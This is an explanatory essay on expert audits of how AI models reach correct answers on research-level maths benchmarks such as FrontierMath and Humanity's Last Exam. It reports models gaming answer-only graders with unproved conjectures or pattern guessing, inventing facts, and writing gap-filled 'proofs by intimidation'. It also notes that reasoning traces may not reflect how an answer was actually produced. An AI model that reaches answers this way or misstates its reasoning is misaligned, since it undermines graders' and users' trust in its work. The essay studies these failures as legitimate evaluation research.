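# Mathematicians' Audits of How AI Models Reach Correct Answers to Research-Level Problems

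## Answer-checked problems and what reading the solution adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare AI models. The hardest mathematics benchmarks consist largely of answer-checked problems. For each problem, a program or a second model compares the tested model's final answer with a stored reference answer, and the score depends only on that comparison. Two prominent collections of such problems are FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. A model earns the same point for a correct answer whether it proves the answer, extends a pattern from small cases, picks a likely-looking number or reproduces a published result.

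Since 2025, mathematicians and other experts have audited some of these correct answers. In an audit, an expert reads a model's solution to judge how the model reached its answer, apart from whether the answer is correct. Four terms help describe what auditors find. An answer is rigorous when it follows from an argument that justifies every essential step, and heuristic when it rests on a plausible but unproved step. It is guessed when the solver proposes it without an argument that rules out the alternatives. It is recalled when the answer or the decisive result comes from memory or from a paper found by search, rather than from a derivation.

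The auditors themselves used other labels. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, had mathematicians rate solutions on a scale whose top mark, 5, meant the model had solved the problem without skipping any of the intended reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, had experts mark each solution as "hack" or "clean" and name the kind of shortcut. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, worked on physics questions and recorded the first false step in each solution. The four words therefore provide a common vocabulary for describing audits but not a common scale, so a percentage from one audit can't be converted into a percentage from another.

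### Why benchmark makers grade the answer

Short answers are easy to check because a script can compare two integers almost instantly, and the result does not depend on who runs it. *First Proof* (2026), a project that tests AI systems on questions from its authors' unpublished research, notes that FrontierMath's short answers also suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct outputs. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it is the same whether the model proved that answer or extrapolated it correctly, so the training does not particularly favor proofs.

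Proofs are hard to grade because only people who know the field can do it reliably. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs that four AI systems attempted for the second round of First Proof. Referees do not always agree, so the paper's test set, drawn from these reports, includes only proofs that they unanimously judged either to need major revisions or to be essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for unsolved problems calls the evaluation of ordinary mathematical papers "labor intensive and error-prone even for humans".

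Automatic graders for proofs exist, but their makers do not yet fully rely on them. *IMO-ProofBench*, a set of Olympiad-style proof problems, comes with a grader that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces this grader but still bases all its main results on grading by human experts, which it treats as the gold standard, though it acknowledges that the cost and time of expert grading limit research at scale. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) adds that heavy reliance on expert grading makes results hard to reproduce.

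The objection to answer checking is that it tests something mathematicians do not much value by itself. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that mathematicians accept a claim because someone has proved it, and reject a result based on faulty reasoning even when the number is right. They propose having models write proofs in a very small formal language that a program can check line by line. This requires no expert reader and no guesswork, but in the paper it works for problems in elementary logic, chosen so that mathematical knowledge does not help. Research problems require a great deal of that knowledge, and the practical choice for them has mostly been between a quick check of the answer and a slow reading of the argument. An audit is a compromise in which the benchmark keeps the quick check and experts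 read a sample of the solutions.

### FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the *FrontierMath* benchmark on 8 November 2024. Epoch AI had developed its several hundred problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Every problem had to be new and unpublished so that it could not be in a model's training data. Every answer had to be one a computer can verify, either an exact integer or an object, such as a matrix or a formula, that can be represented in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

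In this format, a mathematician who wants to test whether a model has mastered a piece of theory cannot ask for the theorem itself. The problem must instead lead to a computation that, ideally, nobody could finish without the theorem. In one published sample, the solver has to use theory to construct a polynomial of degree 19 that meets stated structural conditions, but the grader receives only the resulting answer.

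Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current test procedure. The model can reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It then submits a short Python function, named `answer`, that returns the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The prompt includes an instruction to explain the reasoning before submitting, but the explanation earns no credit. Access to Python matters for what auditors later found, because a model that can run code can work out the first ten cases of a problem in seconds and look for a pattern.

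Besiroglu and colleagues tried to design problems that could not be solved by guessing. They call these problems "guessproof", meaning that the answers are large numbers or complicated objects and that the chance of guessing the right one without the mathematical work is below 1%, though "guess-resistant" is a safer term. Reviewers examined each problem specifically for this property and checked that shortcuts or pattern matching could not, in general, replace understanding. The 1% is a standard that reviewers applied by judgement, not a success rate measured in an experiment.

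Other mathematicians also reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rates of other large machine-learning benchmarks. That estimate was much too low. In a June 2026 revision, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Since the revision, FrontierMath has had 338 problems. Epoch AI describes the 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and the 43 in Tier 4 are research-level mathematics. All but twelve are private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to their solutions, except for a held-out set whose solutions Epoch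 AI has not shared. This rules out one possible source of a recalled answer when an OpenAI model answers a held-out problem.

At the launch, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to audit. By June 2025, Ho and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o4-mini outscored the average team of mathematicians in a competition Epoch AI ran. From then on, how the models got their correct answers mattered much more.

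### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. The questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors at over 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and an offer of co-authorship. The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

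About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest require an exact short answer. The tested model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and a second model then compares the answer with the reference. The second model is instructed not to try to solve the problem and to judge only whether the two answers match. Questions that begin "Give a proof of..." were excluded. Reviewers were told to give them a score of 0 because they could not be graded automatically.

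To guard against guessing, Phan and colleagues screened each question before submission with several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. They also encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by adding options, when a model got it right with faulty reasoning.

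This filter offers weaker protection than FrontierMath does. It shows that 2024 models failed on a question, but not that a later model couldn't reach the answer by a shortcut, and it has no numerical threshold. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, which is twenty times the 1% ceiling that Besiroglu and colleagues set.

In the first round of review, reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the best questions. Reviewers spent an estimated three to five minutes per question and did not have to verify the author's solution if that would take longer than five minutes. So the makers of an answer-checked benchmark, with thousands of written solutions to review, could not read them all closely either. They later made up for some of this with a public bounty for errors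 and audits of 200 questions at a time, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers unphysical or incorrect, so an auditor of this benchmark cannot assume that an answer marked correct does more than match the key.

### Four routes to 1,276

An invented problem shows what the score leaves out. A baker makes 50 straight cuts across a round cake. Every two cuts cross inside the cake, and no three cross at one point. How many pieces are there? The answer is 1,276.

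A rigorous solution can count the pieces that each cut adds. Cut number *n* crosses the *n* − 1 earlier cuts at *n* − 1 different points, which divide it into *n* segments. Each segment splits one existing piece in two, so cut number *n* adds *n* pieces. The uncut cake is one piece, so after 50 cuts there are 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 1 + 1,275 = 1,276 pieces.

A heuristic solver draws a few cakes and counts the pieces. One cut gives 2 pieces, two give 4, three give 7 and four give 11. The increases are 2, 3 and 4, and the solver assumes they keep growing by one, which also gives 1,276 pieces for 50 cuts, but the drawings don't guarantee that the pattern continues. In a well-known variant, one marks points on the rim of the cake and cuts along every line joining two of them, again with no three cuts crossing at one point inside the cake. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, but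 six give 31, not 32. Fifty points give 231,526 pieces, while doubling would have predicted about 563 trillion.

Someone who guesses might notice that 50 cuts make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 crossings, suppose that the number of pieces must be a little larger, and write 1,276 with no reason to prefer it to 1,226 or 1,275. Someone who recalls the answer recognises the puzzle and knows that its answers form the lazy caterer's sequence, whose formula, (*n*² + *n* + 2)/2, gives 2,552/2 = 1,276 for *n* = 50.

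FrontierMath's threshold would not have kept all of these solvers out. A random guess among the 9,000 four-digit numbers would hit 1,276 far less than 1% of the time, so the cake problem easily counts as guess-resistant by that measure, but a solver who extends the pattern gets the answer every time. To prevent this, a problem's author has to make the small cases misleading or too hard to compute, and it is hard to tell in advance whether that has worked. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that because the answers are numbers or SymPy objects, a model can sometimes find the right one without the intended proof. In one case they report, the model formed a correct conjecture and applied it without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing".

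### Where the labels overlap

Another solution of the cake problem treats the cuts as a network. The cuts cross at 1,225 points and meet the rim at 100, which makes 1,325 points in all. Each cut is divided into 50 segments, for a total of 2,500, and the rim adds 100 arcs, which makes 2,600 lines. Euler's formula for connected flat networks gives the number of enclosed regions as lines minus points plus one, which is 2,600 − 1,325 + 1 = 1,276. The solver recalls Euler's formula without proving it, but the argument is still rigorous because any proof may cite an established theorem. A recalled result undermines a solution only when it replaces what the problem was meant to test.

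The network solution may also differ completely from what the problem's author had in mind, but that does not count against it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who are otherwise severe on shortcuts, accept those that rest on sound theory. Ren and colleagues define a hack as a correct answer for which the solver, at an essential step, replaced the ability under test with a strategy that experts would not accept. Their definition does not limit acceptable strategies to the reference solution. Numerical computation is a hack when it replaces an expected derivation, but not when it confirms a result the solver has already derived.

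Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a model writes a program that places 50 suitable cuts on one particular cake and counts the pieces exactly. The count is certain for that cake, but the model has not shown that every other arrangement gives the same number. That follows only if one assumes the problem has a single answer. This assumption is very safe in a benchmark with stored reference answers, but in a research paper it would be a missing proof. An auditor could reasonably call the solution rigorous or heuristic, depending on how much the solution may rely on the question's wording as a premise.

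The auditors' schemes classify even simple cases differently. The solver who extends the pattern writes that each further cut adds one more piece than the last, which is true but unproved. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, an unsupported but plausible claim is not an error, so this solution would contain no false step. Ren and colleagues would count it as a hack, specifically pattern guessing. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it would score below 5.

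Suppose a solver starts from no pieces instead of one, says that the first cut adds two pieces instead of one, and counts correctly from there. The two mistakes cancel, and the total is again 1,276. None of the four words fits this solution well. Yeadon and colleagues list cancelling errors, memorised items and lucky guesses as ways to reach a correct answer without a valid argument, and they would mark the false step. Ren and colleagues would more likely call the solution an ordinary reasoning error than a hack, since the solver attempted the required derivation.

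None of these three audits sorts solutions into all four categories. Ren and colleagues' shortcut types come closest, but their "answer guessing" type combines guessed and recalled answers. It covers any plausible answer that the model checks only for consistency with the question, often one recalled from memory.

### What the auditor is given to read

Auditors also work from different texts. The models, often called reasoning models, generate a long working text before they answer. The full, unedited text is the raw reasoning trace, and developers usually don't release it. They may instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the trace. The written solution is separate from both. It is the explanation that the model gives the user along with its final answer.

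Ho and colleagues had raw traces from OpenAI, which they note they cannot usually obtain. Yeadon and colleagues worked from written solutions in a prescribed format, with numbered steps and a boxed final answer. The experts who labelled solutions for Ren and colleagues read what models wrote when asked to reason step by step.

Readers can label the same model run differently depending on which record of it they see. Suppose a model counts the pieces for one to six cuts in Python, sees the pattern, computes 1,276, and only then finds the argument about segments. Its written solution may contain only that argument, and a reader would rightly call it rigorous. A reader of the raw trace would see that the model found the answer heuristically and proved it afterwards, as mathematicians often do. A summary might mention only that the model "examined small cases and derived a formula", which wouldn't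 show whether a proof existed. Even the raw trace is imperfect evidence, since the text a model generates need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Ho and colleagues mention this difficulty but did not pursue it in their survey.

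## 2024 to June 2025: fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini-high's raw reasoning

### High scores and weak proofs

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model o3 had answered about 25% of FrontierMath's problems correctly. Six weeks earlier, no leading model had solved more than 2%. The 25% was the higher of two scores on OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI did not explain what it measured. The forum post *o3* put the lower score at about 7% and presumed that it came from a single attempt at each problem.

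On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, which users could set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. At high effort, the model is usually called o3-mini-high and generates a longer working text before it answers. OpenAI (2025) claimed that o3-mini-high, when prompted to use Python, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of those in T3, then the most challenging tier. OpenAI called both numbers provisional.

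Outsiders couldn't see the FrontierMath problems, but they could now try the model on other mathematics. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025 on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes one such test, which puzzled the man who ran it. He worked for the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, and had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as a student. The announcement of o3's score had alarmed him. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had told him the next day that he too was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO".

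Yet o3-mini-high, which scored in the same range, could not solve any recent IMO problem as far as the author knew. He tested it mainly on KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian contest for secondary-school students, and judged it about as good as Hungary's best eighth-grader. One problem asked whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers, landing on each exactly once, so that its jump lengths also include every positive integer exactly once. It can, and five Hungarian eighth- and ninth-graders had solved the problem. The model failed at every attempt and consistently got even the final answer wrong.

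The author considered two explanations. One was that OpenAI might have got more out of the model than he could in a chat window, by giving it more time, tools and attempts. The set-up clearly mattered, since o3-mini-high had scored only 11% in Epoch AI's own test, about a third of OpenAI's figure. But he doubted that it mattered enough, because the model seemed to go in circles on his problems and he could not see how Python would help it write a proof.

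He put more weight on the format of the problems. The AIME, an American school contest, also asks only for integers, and by OpenAI's count o3-mini-high scored 83.6% on its 2024 problems. In his experience, the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and the hard part is calculating correctly under time pressure. He had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed few new ideas, despite their advanced vocabulary. As evidence he pointed to the model's 28% on Tier 3, which was only slightly below its score on the whole set even though Tier 3 problems were supposed to be much harder. This evidence is weak because, as he noted, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3 in Epoch AI's tests.

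He also explained why this doubt would make later scores hard to interpret. If the next model scored 60%, it might have improved slightly and solved more of the problems that needed no new idea, or it might have begun to reason like a researcher. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the score. He proposed grading proofs, which he thought an experienced contest grader could do nearly as objectively as checking final answers.

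Glazer replied in the comments. He confirmed the 11% and wrote that Epoch AI did not know what lay behind OpenAI's higher scores, though he was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. He also had the raw reasoning traces from the high-scoring o3-mini run, which the post's author did not. In these extremely long traces, the model carried on an internal dialogue, did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and hallucinations, and backtracked until it found a path to a solution in which it was confident. Glazer was already surveying the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the traces. The post's author called this an interesting update but said that he still didn't know how capable a model with a 32% score should be.

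His objection and Glazer's reply are compatible. A model can be good at catching its own mistakes, and so at reaching correct numbers, without ever proving that the numbers are correct. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, made a related point that April in *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2025), an online discussion among users of the proof language Lean. They were discussing *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a paper that tested the latest public models on the proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and reported an average score under 2 points out of 42. Buzzard compared FrontierMath's design to a compression algorithm, since a single number has to stand in for a long stretch of accurate reasoning. He thought the benchmark had instead shown that making an educated guess at a number is far easier than deriving it rigorously, and that its scores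 therefore overstated what models could do.

Others in the discussion were more cautious about the Olympiad result. Oliver Nash said the problems were too hard to give much signal, and that many capable mathematicians without contest training would also do dismally on them. Within a day, another participant reported that the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the same problems. Low marks for proofs therefore didn't show how a model had reached any particular FrontierMath answer. Finding that out required someone to read solutions that ended in a correct answer.

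### Sound solutions behind correct contest answers

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, April 2025) did this for contest mathematics. It used problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, the lists of candidate problems for each year's contest. These need only school mathematics but demand original ideas. Seven evaluators read solutions by five models and marked each one correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each evaluator was a former national-level Olympiad medallist or had finished or was working towards a relevant doctorate. A solution counted as correct only if it dealt with the whole problem and contained no significant error. A team leader checked that the evaluators applied the definitions consistently.

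For every solution that fell short, the evaluators named one or more of six fallacies:

- proof by example, a general conclusion drawn from a few cases;
- proposal without verification, a method put forward with no argument that it works;
- inventing wrong facts, such as a theorem that does not exist;
- begging the question, an argument that assumes what it has to prove;
- solution by trial and error, in which the model tries candidates until some fit and does not explain why no others would;
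- calculation mistakes serious enough to undermine the conclusion.

One of their examples of proof by example is closely related to the cake problem. King Arthur builds a labyrinth from *n* infinite straight walls, with no two parallel and no three meeting at one point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. At every crossing, a door connects the two opposite corners where a red side meets a blue one. Morgana then places knights so that no two can ever meet, and the problem asks for the largest number she can always place. The model worked out 2 knights for one wall, 3 for two and 4 for three, and answered *n* + 1 from the pattern.

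That answer is correct, and the argument missing from the model's solution is short. The walls divide the plane into (*n*² + *n* + 2)/2 regions, the same number as the pieces of the cake. There is one door for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crossings. Each door reduces the number of separate groups of regions by at most one, so at least (*n*² + *n* + 2)/2 − *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = *n* + 1 groups remain, and Morgana can put a knight in each. A full solution must also show that Merlin can paint the walls so that exactly *n* + 1 groups remain. He can choose an "up" direction that makes no wall vertical and paint the upper side of every wall red. Every door then leads from left to right, and no region has more than one door on its left, so the doors never form a loop and each reduces the number of groups by exactly one. The model's solution contained neither half of this argument, but an answer checker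 would have given it full credit.

Mahdavi and colleagues then looked separately at the problems with a definite final answer. The last column of the table shows what share of the solutions with a correct final answer were fully correct.

| Model | Correct final answers | Correct solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Thinking) | 43.8% | 0% |
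| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Solutions that gave a final answer more often used proof by example or trial and error. On problems that asked only for a proof, where a pattern from small cases gives no answer to submit, invented facts and unverified proposals were more frequent. This difference supports Mahdavi and colleagues' interpretation of the table, that the models often reached their answers through heuristics and educated guesses.

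The exact percentages are less reliable, because Mahdavi and colleagues do not give the counts behind them. The figures for o3-mini could come from as few as 29 problems, with 14 correct answers and 2 sound solutions, and those for o1 could come from a single sound solution among 8 correct answers. The full collection has 455 problems, but the evaluators seem to have graded far fewer solutions per model. DeepSeek's overall rate of correct solutions was 3.8%, which matches 4 out of 104 but no whole number out of 455. If 2 of o3-mini's 14 correct answers had sound solutions, an exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 43%, so even at the upper end, most of its correct contest answers would lack a sound solution.

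For the OpenAI models, the evaluators read only the written solutions, because OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden. A model's reasoning might have contained a better argument than its written solution did. Ho and colleagues were able to look at o3-mini-high's raw reasoning.

### How Epoch AI carried out the survey

Ho and colleagues, who included Glazer, published their results on 6 June 2025. They asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 unsummarised reasoning traces of o3-mini-high on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen ended in a correct answer and 16 in a wrong one. The mathematicians rated several qualities of the reasoning on scales from 1 to 5 and added written comments. At least some of them read attempts at problems they had written themselves, as Glazer had planned. A problem's author is well placed to notice a missing step because they know which step the problem was meant to require.

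OpenAI tested the model on a subset of FrontierMath with its own scaffold, the software that passes a model its instructions and tools, and then sent traces to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues did not receive all of them and had no access to the code or tools behind the runs. They warned that the model's performance probably differed from what they would have measured themselves. OpenAI developed the model, owned most of the benchmark and supplied the evidence, but the mathematicians could not have read the raw traces without its cooperation.

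This arrangement also leaves open the possibility that the model recalled some answers. OpenAI had the solutions to all the problems except a held-out set, which Epoch AI planned at 50 problems. Ho and colleagues do not say whether any of the 29 traces concerned that set. Nothing in their survey suggests that the model had seen the solutions, and a trace full of experiments and wrong turns would be an odd way to reproduce a memorised answer. But the readers were not testing for recall, and their ratings had no category for it.

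### The correct answers and the unproved conjecture

For each of the 13 correct answers, the mathematicians rated how much the model had "cheesed" the problem by using a shortcut, with 5 meaning no cheesing. Ho and colleagues wrote that cheesing occurred in "a substantial minority" of the correct answers, but that more often than not the model solved the problem without it. At least 7 of the 13 solutions must therefore have scored 5.

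They described one case of cheesing in some detail without revealing the problem, which is private. The model explored the problem informally and arrived at a general conjecture, which was correct. A mathematician writing a research paper would next have tried to prove it, and proving it was part of the reasoning the problem was meant to require. The model instead applied the conjecture to the case in the question without attempting a proof, and submitted the resulting number. The number matched the reference answer, so the model received full credit.

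Ho and colleagues say that in such a situation a model "essentially guesses" the answer, but "heuristic" is more exact here. The model had reasons for its conjecture, and the final calculation depended on that conjecture. It skipped the step that distinguishes patterns that continue beyond the small cases, as with straight cuts of the cake, from patterns that fail, as with points on the rim, where the pattern breaks down at the sixth point. If this conjecture had been of the second kind, the same procedure would have produced a wrong answer, and nothing in the trace would have indicated the error.

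The mathematician who read this trace thought the model "falls well short of a human mathematician" in not proving its conjecture. That is a fair judgment of the model as a researcher, but a harsher one of how it handled the task, which gave credit only for the number. A student taking the AIME who spots a pattern also writes down the answer and moves on, and the score does not show whether the student could have proved it. Similarly, the trace shows that the model did not try to prove the conjecture, but not whether it could have.

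Other readers noticed the same informality in traces they judged less severely. One called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with a mathematician's curiosity, which looked for low-effort experiments to help it understand a problem. Another found its first formulations rough and its language imprecise, with corner cases that would not pass in a written paper. A score of 5 for cheesing therefore does not mean that a solution is rigorous, because the rating measured whether the model had gone through the intended reasoning, which it can do loosely. Read literally, the scale could also mark down a sound argument that the problem's author had not foreseen. Ho and colleagues do not explain how readers were to score such a solution.

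They rejected the idea that mere laziness kept the model from reasoning more formally. One reader had observed that it readily did computations and wrote code, which is tedious work. They suggested instead that formal reasoning in the mathematicians' sense might be rare in the text models first learn from, and that later training brings it out only imperfectly. Mahdavi and colleagues, who had found invented facts to be the most common fallacy in four of their five models, suspected reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Neither group tested its explanation, and both could be right.

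### Knowledge, hallucinations and near misses

The readers all agreed that the model knew a great deal of mathematics. On about 19 of the 29 traces (66%), they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for invoking relevant results from the literature. Some problem authors had deliberately disguised the techniques their problems required, but the readers generally found that the model could still draw on the right theorems. Ho and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was not merely reproducing memorised solutions. The finding also partly answers the suspicion in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that many of the problems only looked hard, though recognising a disguised theorem is a different skill from inventing a new argument.

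The readers found the model weak in the second skill. One compared it to a keen graduate student who can name many authors and results but has not absorbed them. Another, reading an attempt at a combinatorics problem, wrote that the model had a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. A third supposed that a model might find an Olympiad problem for eighth-graders harder than counting the points on a hyperelliptic curve over a large finite field. Known theory and a computer can do most of the second task, though it sounds far more advanced. The forum author had found something similar with his school-contest problems, and these readers reached it by watching the model work on advanced ones.

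About 75% of the traces, or roughly 22 of 29, contained hallucinations. The model often recalled a term or formula incorrectly. Sometimes it named a relevant formula but used a placeholder for details it could not recall, and in some traces it tried to fetch information from web addresses that do not exist.

If 22 of the 29 traces, or about 75%, contained hallucinations, only 7 were free of them, so at least 6 of the 13 correct answers came from traces with a hallucination. This fits Glazer's earlier remark that the model caught many of its own errors. A raw trace includes every abandoned attempt, and a false formula does no harm if the model discards it before the end. The survey did not separate the hallucinations on which a final answer depended from those the model had dropped.

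Only around 18% of the wrong answers, about 3 of 16, were very close to being right. In one of these, a problem on partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum), the model did nearly everything but failed to add up its outputs over a range. The problem's author was impressed and commented that this one step would have made the answer correct. An answer checker therefore errs in both directions. It gave full credit to a solution built around an unproved conjecture and none to one that lacked a final summation.

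The mathematicians disagreed most about whether the model reasoned like a human. Ho and colleagues attributed much of the spread in ratings to the model's odd mixture of abilities. It explored different approaches much as a person would, but it was extremely wordy and, in one reader's words, "oddly neurotic" about submitting its answer. In some traces it repeatedly wrote that it was finished, but occasionally expressed doubt and recalculated the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that people might also seem neurotic if others could read all their thoughts.

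### What thirteen answers can show

The share of shortcut solutions is based on 13 answers, too few to estimate a percentage precisely. If 6 of the 13 solutions involved cheesing, the exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 19% to 75%. If the underlying rate were 19%, 6 or more of 13 solutions would involve cheesing only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 75%, 6 or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time. The next table gives the interval for 6, the largest count that the description by Ho and colleagues allows, and for some smaller counts.

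| Correct answers that scored below 5 | Share of 13 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 5% to 54% |
| 4 | 31% | 9% to 61% |
| 5 | 38% | 14% to 68% |
| 6 | 46% | 19% to 75% |

Whichever count is used, the interval includes rates above one half. Ho and colleagues could report that most of these 13 answers involved no cheesing, but the sample cannot establish the same for most of the model's correct answers on FrontierMath. It also cannot usefully correct the benchmark score, because removing shortcut solutions from OpenAI's 32% using the interval around 6 in 13 would leave anything from 8% to 26%. The survey does establish that shortcut solutions occurred on problems that reviewers had specifically screened for guessing, since a single well-described case is enough to show this.

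These intervals also assume that the 13 correct answers are a random sample. Nobody outside the project can check this, because Ho and colleagues do not say how the 29 traces were chosen, or whether OpenAI or Epoch AI chose them. The model answered 45% of the 29 correctly, well above the 32% that OpenAI had reported. If the traces came from the run OpenAI reported, a random draw of 29 would contain 13 or more correct answers about one time in ten, so chance could explain the difference. A preference for interesting traces could also explain it, as could differences in which problem authors answered Epoch AI's request. Either kind of selection could raise or lower the share of cheesing, and the intervals do not account for that.

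One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems vary greatly in how easily a solver can guess the answer. He had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint when he wrote his own problems. He added that the mathematician Daniel Litt, another contributor, had said he did not fully take in this requirement. If the problems do vary this much, the share of shortcut solutions in a small sample depends heavily on whose problems are in it.

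The ratings also depend on who read the traces. With 14 mathematicians and 29 traces, each mathematician would have read about two if every trace had one reader. Ho and colleagues do not say whether any trace had two. Without a second reading, nobody can tell how often another mathematician would have given a 4 where the first gave a 5, and that one-point difference decides whether a solution counts as cheesed. Researchers did not measure such agreement closely until 2026. Several of the 13 ratings may also come from the same person. If so, one strict or lenient reader would affect several ratings, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the table suggests.

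In a footnote, Ho and colleagues conceded that a trace may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer, a question with its own research literature. This caveat applies when a reader infers that the model was curious, or that it believed its conjecture because of a few small cases, since these are claims about the process. It does not affect reports about the text itself, such as the absence of any attempt to prove a conjecture.

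### Later models

By the time the survey appeared, OpenAI had released two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, which could use tools such as web search, an improvement that one reader of the traces had wished for. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, o4-mini scored 22% on a small and unrepresentative set of problems, compared with 19% for the average team of human competitors and 35% for all the teams combined. At least one team solved each problem that o4-mini solved.

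The forum author's comparison with the IMO became outdated just as quickly. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* treated this as nothing new, because in May a Google system had already solved a medium-hard problem from that year's USA Olympiad. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once by October 2025, and far stronger models have followed. The percentages for o3-mini-high are therefore a poor guide to current models.

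## Summer and autumn 2025: reading solutions whose reasoning was hidden

Ho and colleagues could read raw traces because OpenAI provided them. The mathematicians who examined newer models later in 2025 mostly used chat products, with the same access as any subscriber, and read what those products displayed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did not show its reasoning, so reviewers had only its written solutions, though some of its solutions to one contest problem appeared to refer to a hidden "thought process". xAI's Grok 4 showed a reasoning summary in its web app.

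Grok 4's written solutions often showed reviewers little of its reasoning. xAI commissioned *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* from Epoch AI, which kept editorial control. The report cites a test by MathArena, a project that grades models on contest mathematics, in which many of Grok 4's initial responses to the 2025 IMO problems were little more than a final answer. Epoch AI also paid two mathematicians to use the model. Bartosz Naskręcki found its reasoning "full of gaps" even after he had coaxed it to justify a conclusion. Greta Panova wrote that it searched at length, kept its response as short as possible and had mastered "handwaving and proofs by intimidation". When a step is missing from such a response, a reader can't tell whether the model never worked it out or didn't write it down.

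### The Berkeley meeting

Epoch AI held its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May to finish the problems for Tier 4. Participants tested their drafts on reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reported that thirty people attended and that each problem o4-mini could not solve earned a $7,500 reward.

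The article relies mainly on the account of Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia who was a leader and judge at the meeting and also worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant. He gave o4-mini a problem that, he said, experts would recognise as an open question in number theory and a good PhD-level problem. He watched it work for about ten minutes. It spent the first two minutes on the literature, and its output then proposed trying a simpler "toy" version in order to learn. A few minutes later the output stated that it was ready for the full problem, and five minutes after that it gave a correct solution, with a note that no citation was necessary "because the mystery number was computed by me!" Ono said he had never seen that kind of reasoning in a model before and called it frightening.

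This is good evidence that the model quickly produced a correct answer to a problem that a specialist considered hard, but much weaker evidence of how the model reached it. Scientific American does not describe anyone checking the argument line by line, and the problem is confidential. A solver can learn the method of proof from a toy version, or use it as the first of the small cases from which to extrapolate, and the boast about computing the number is consistent with either.

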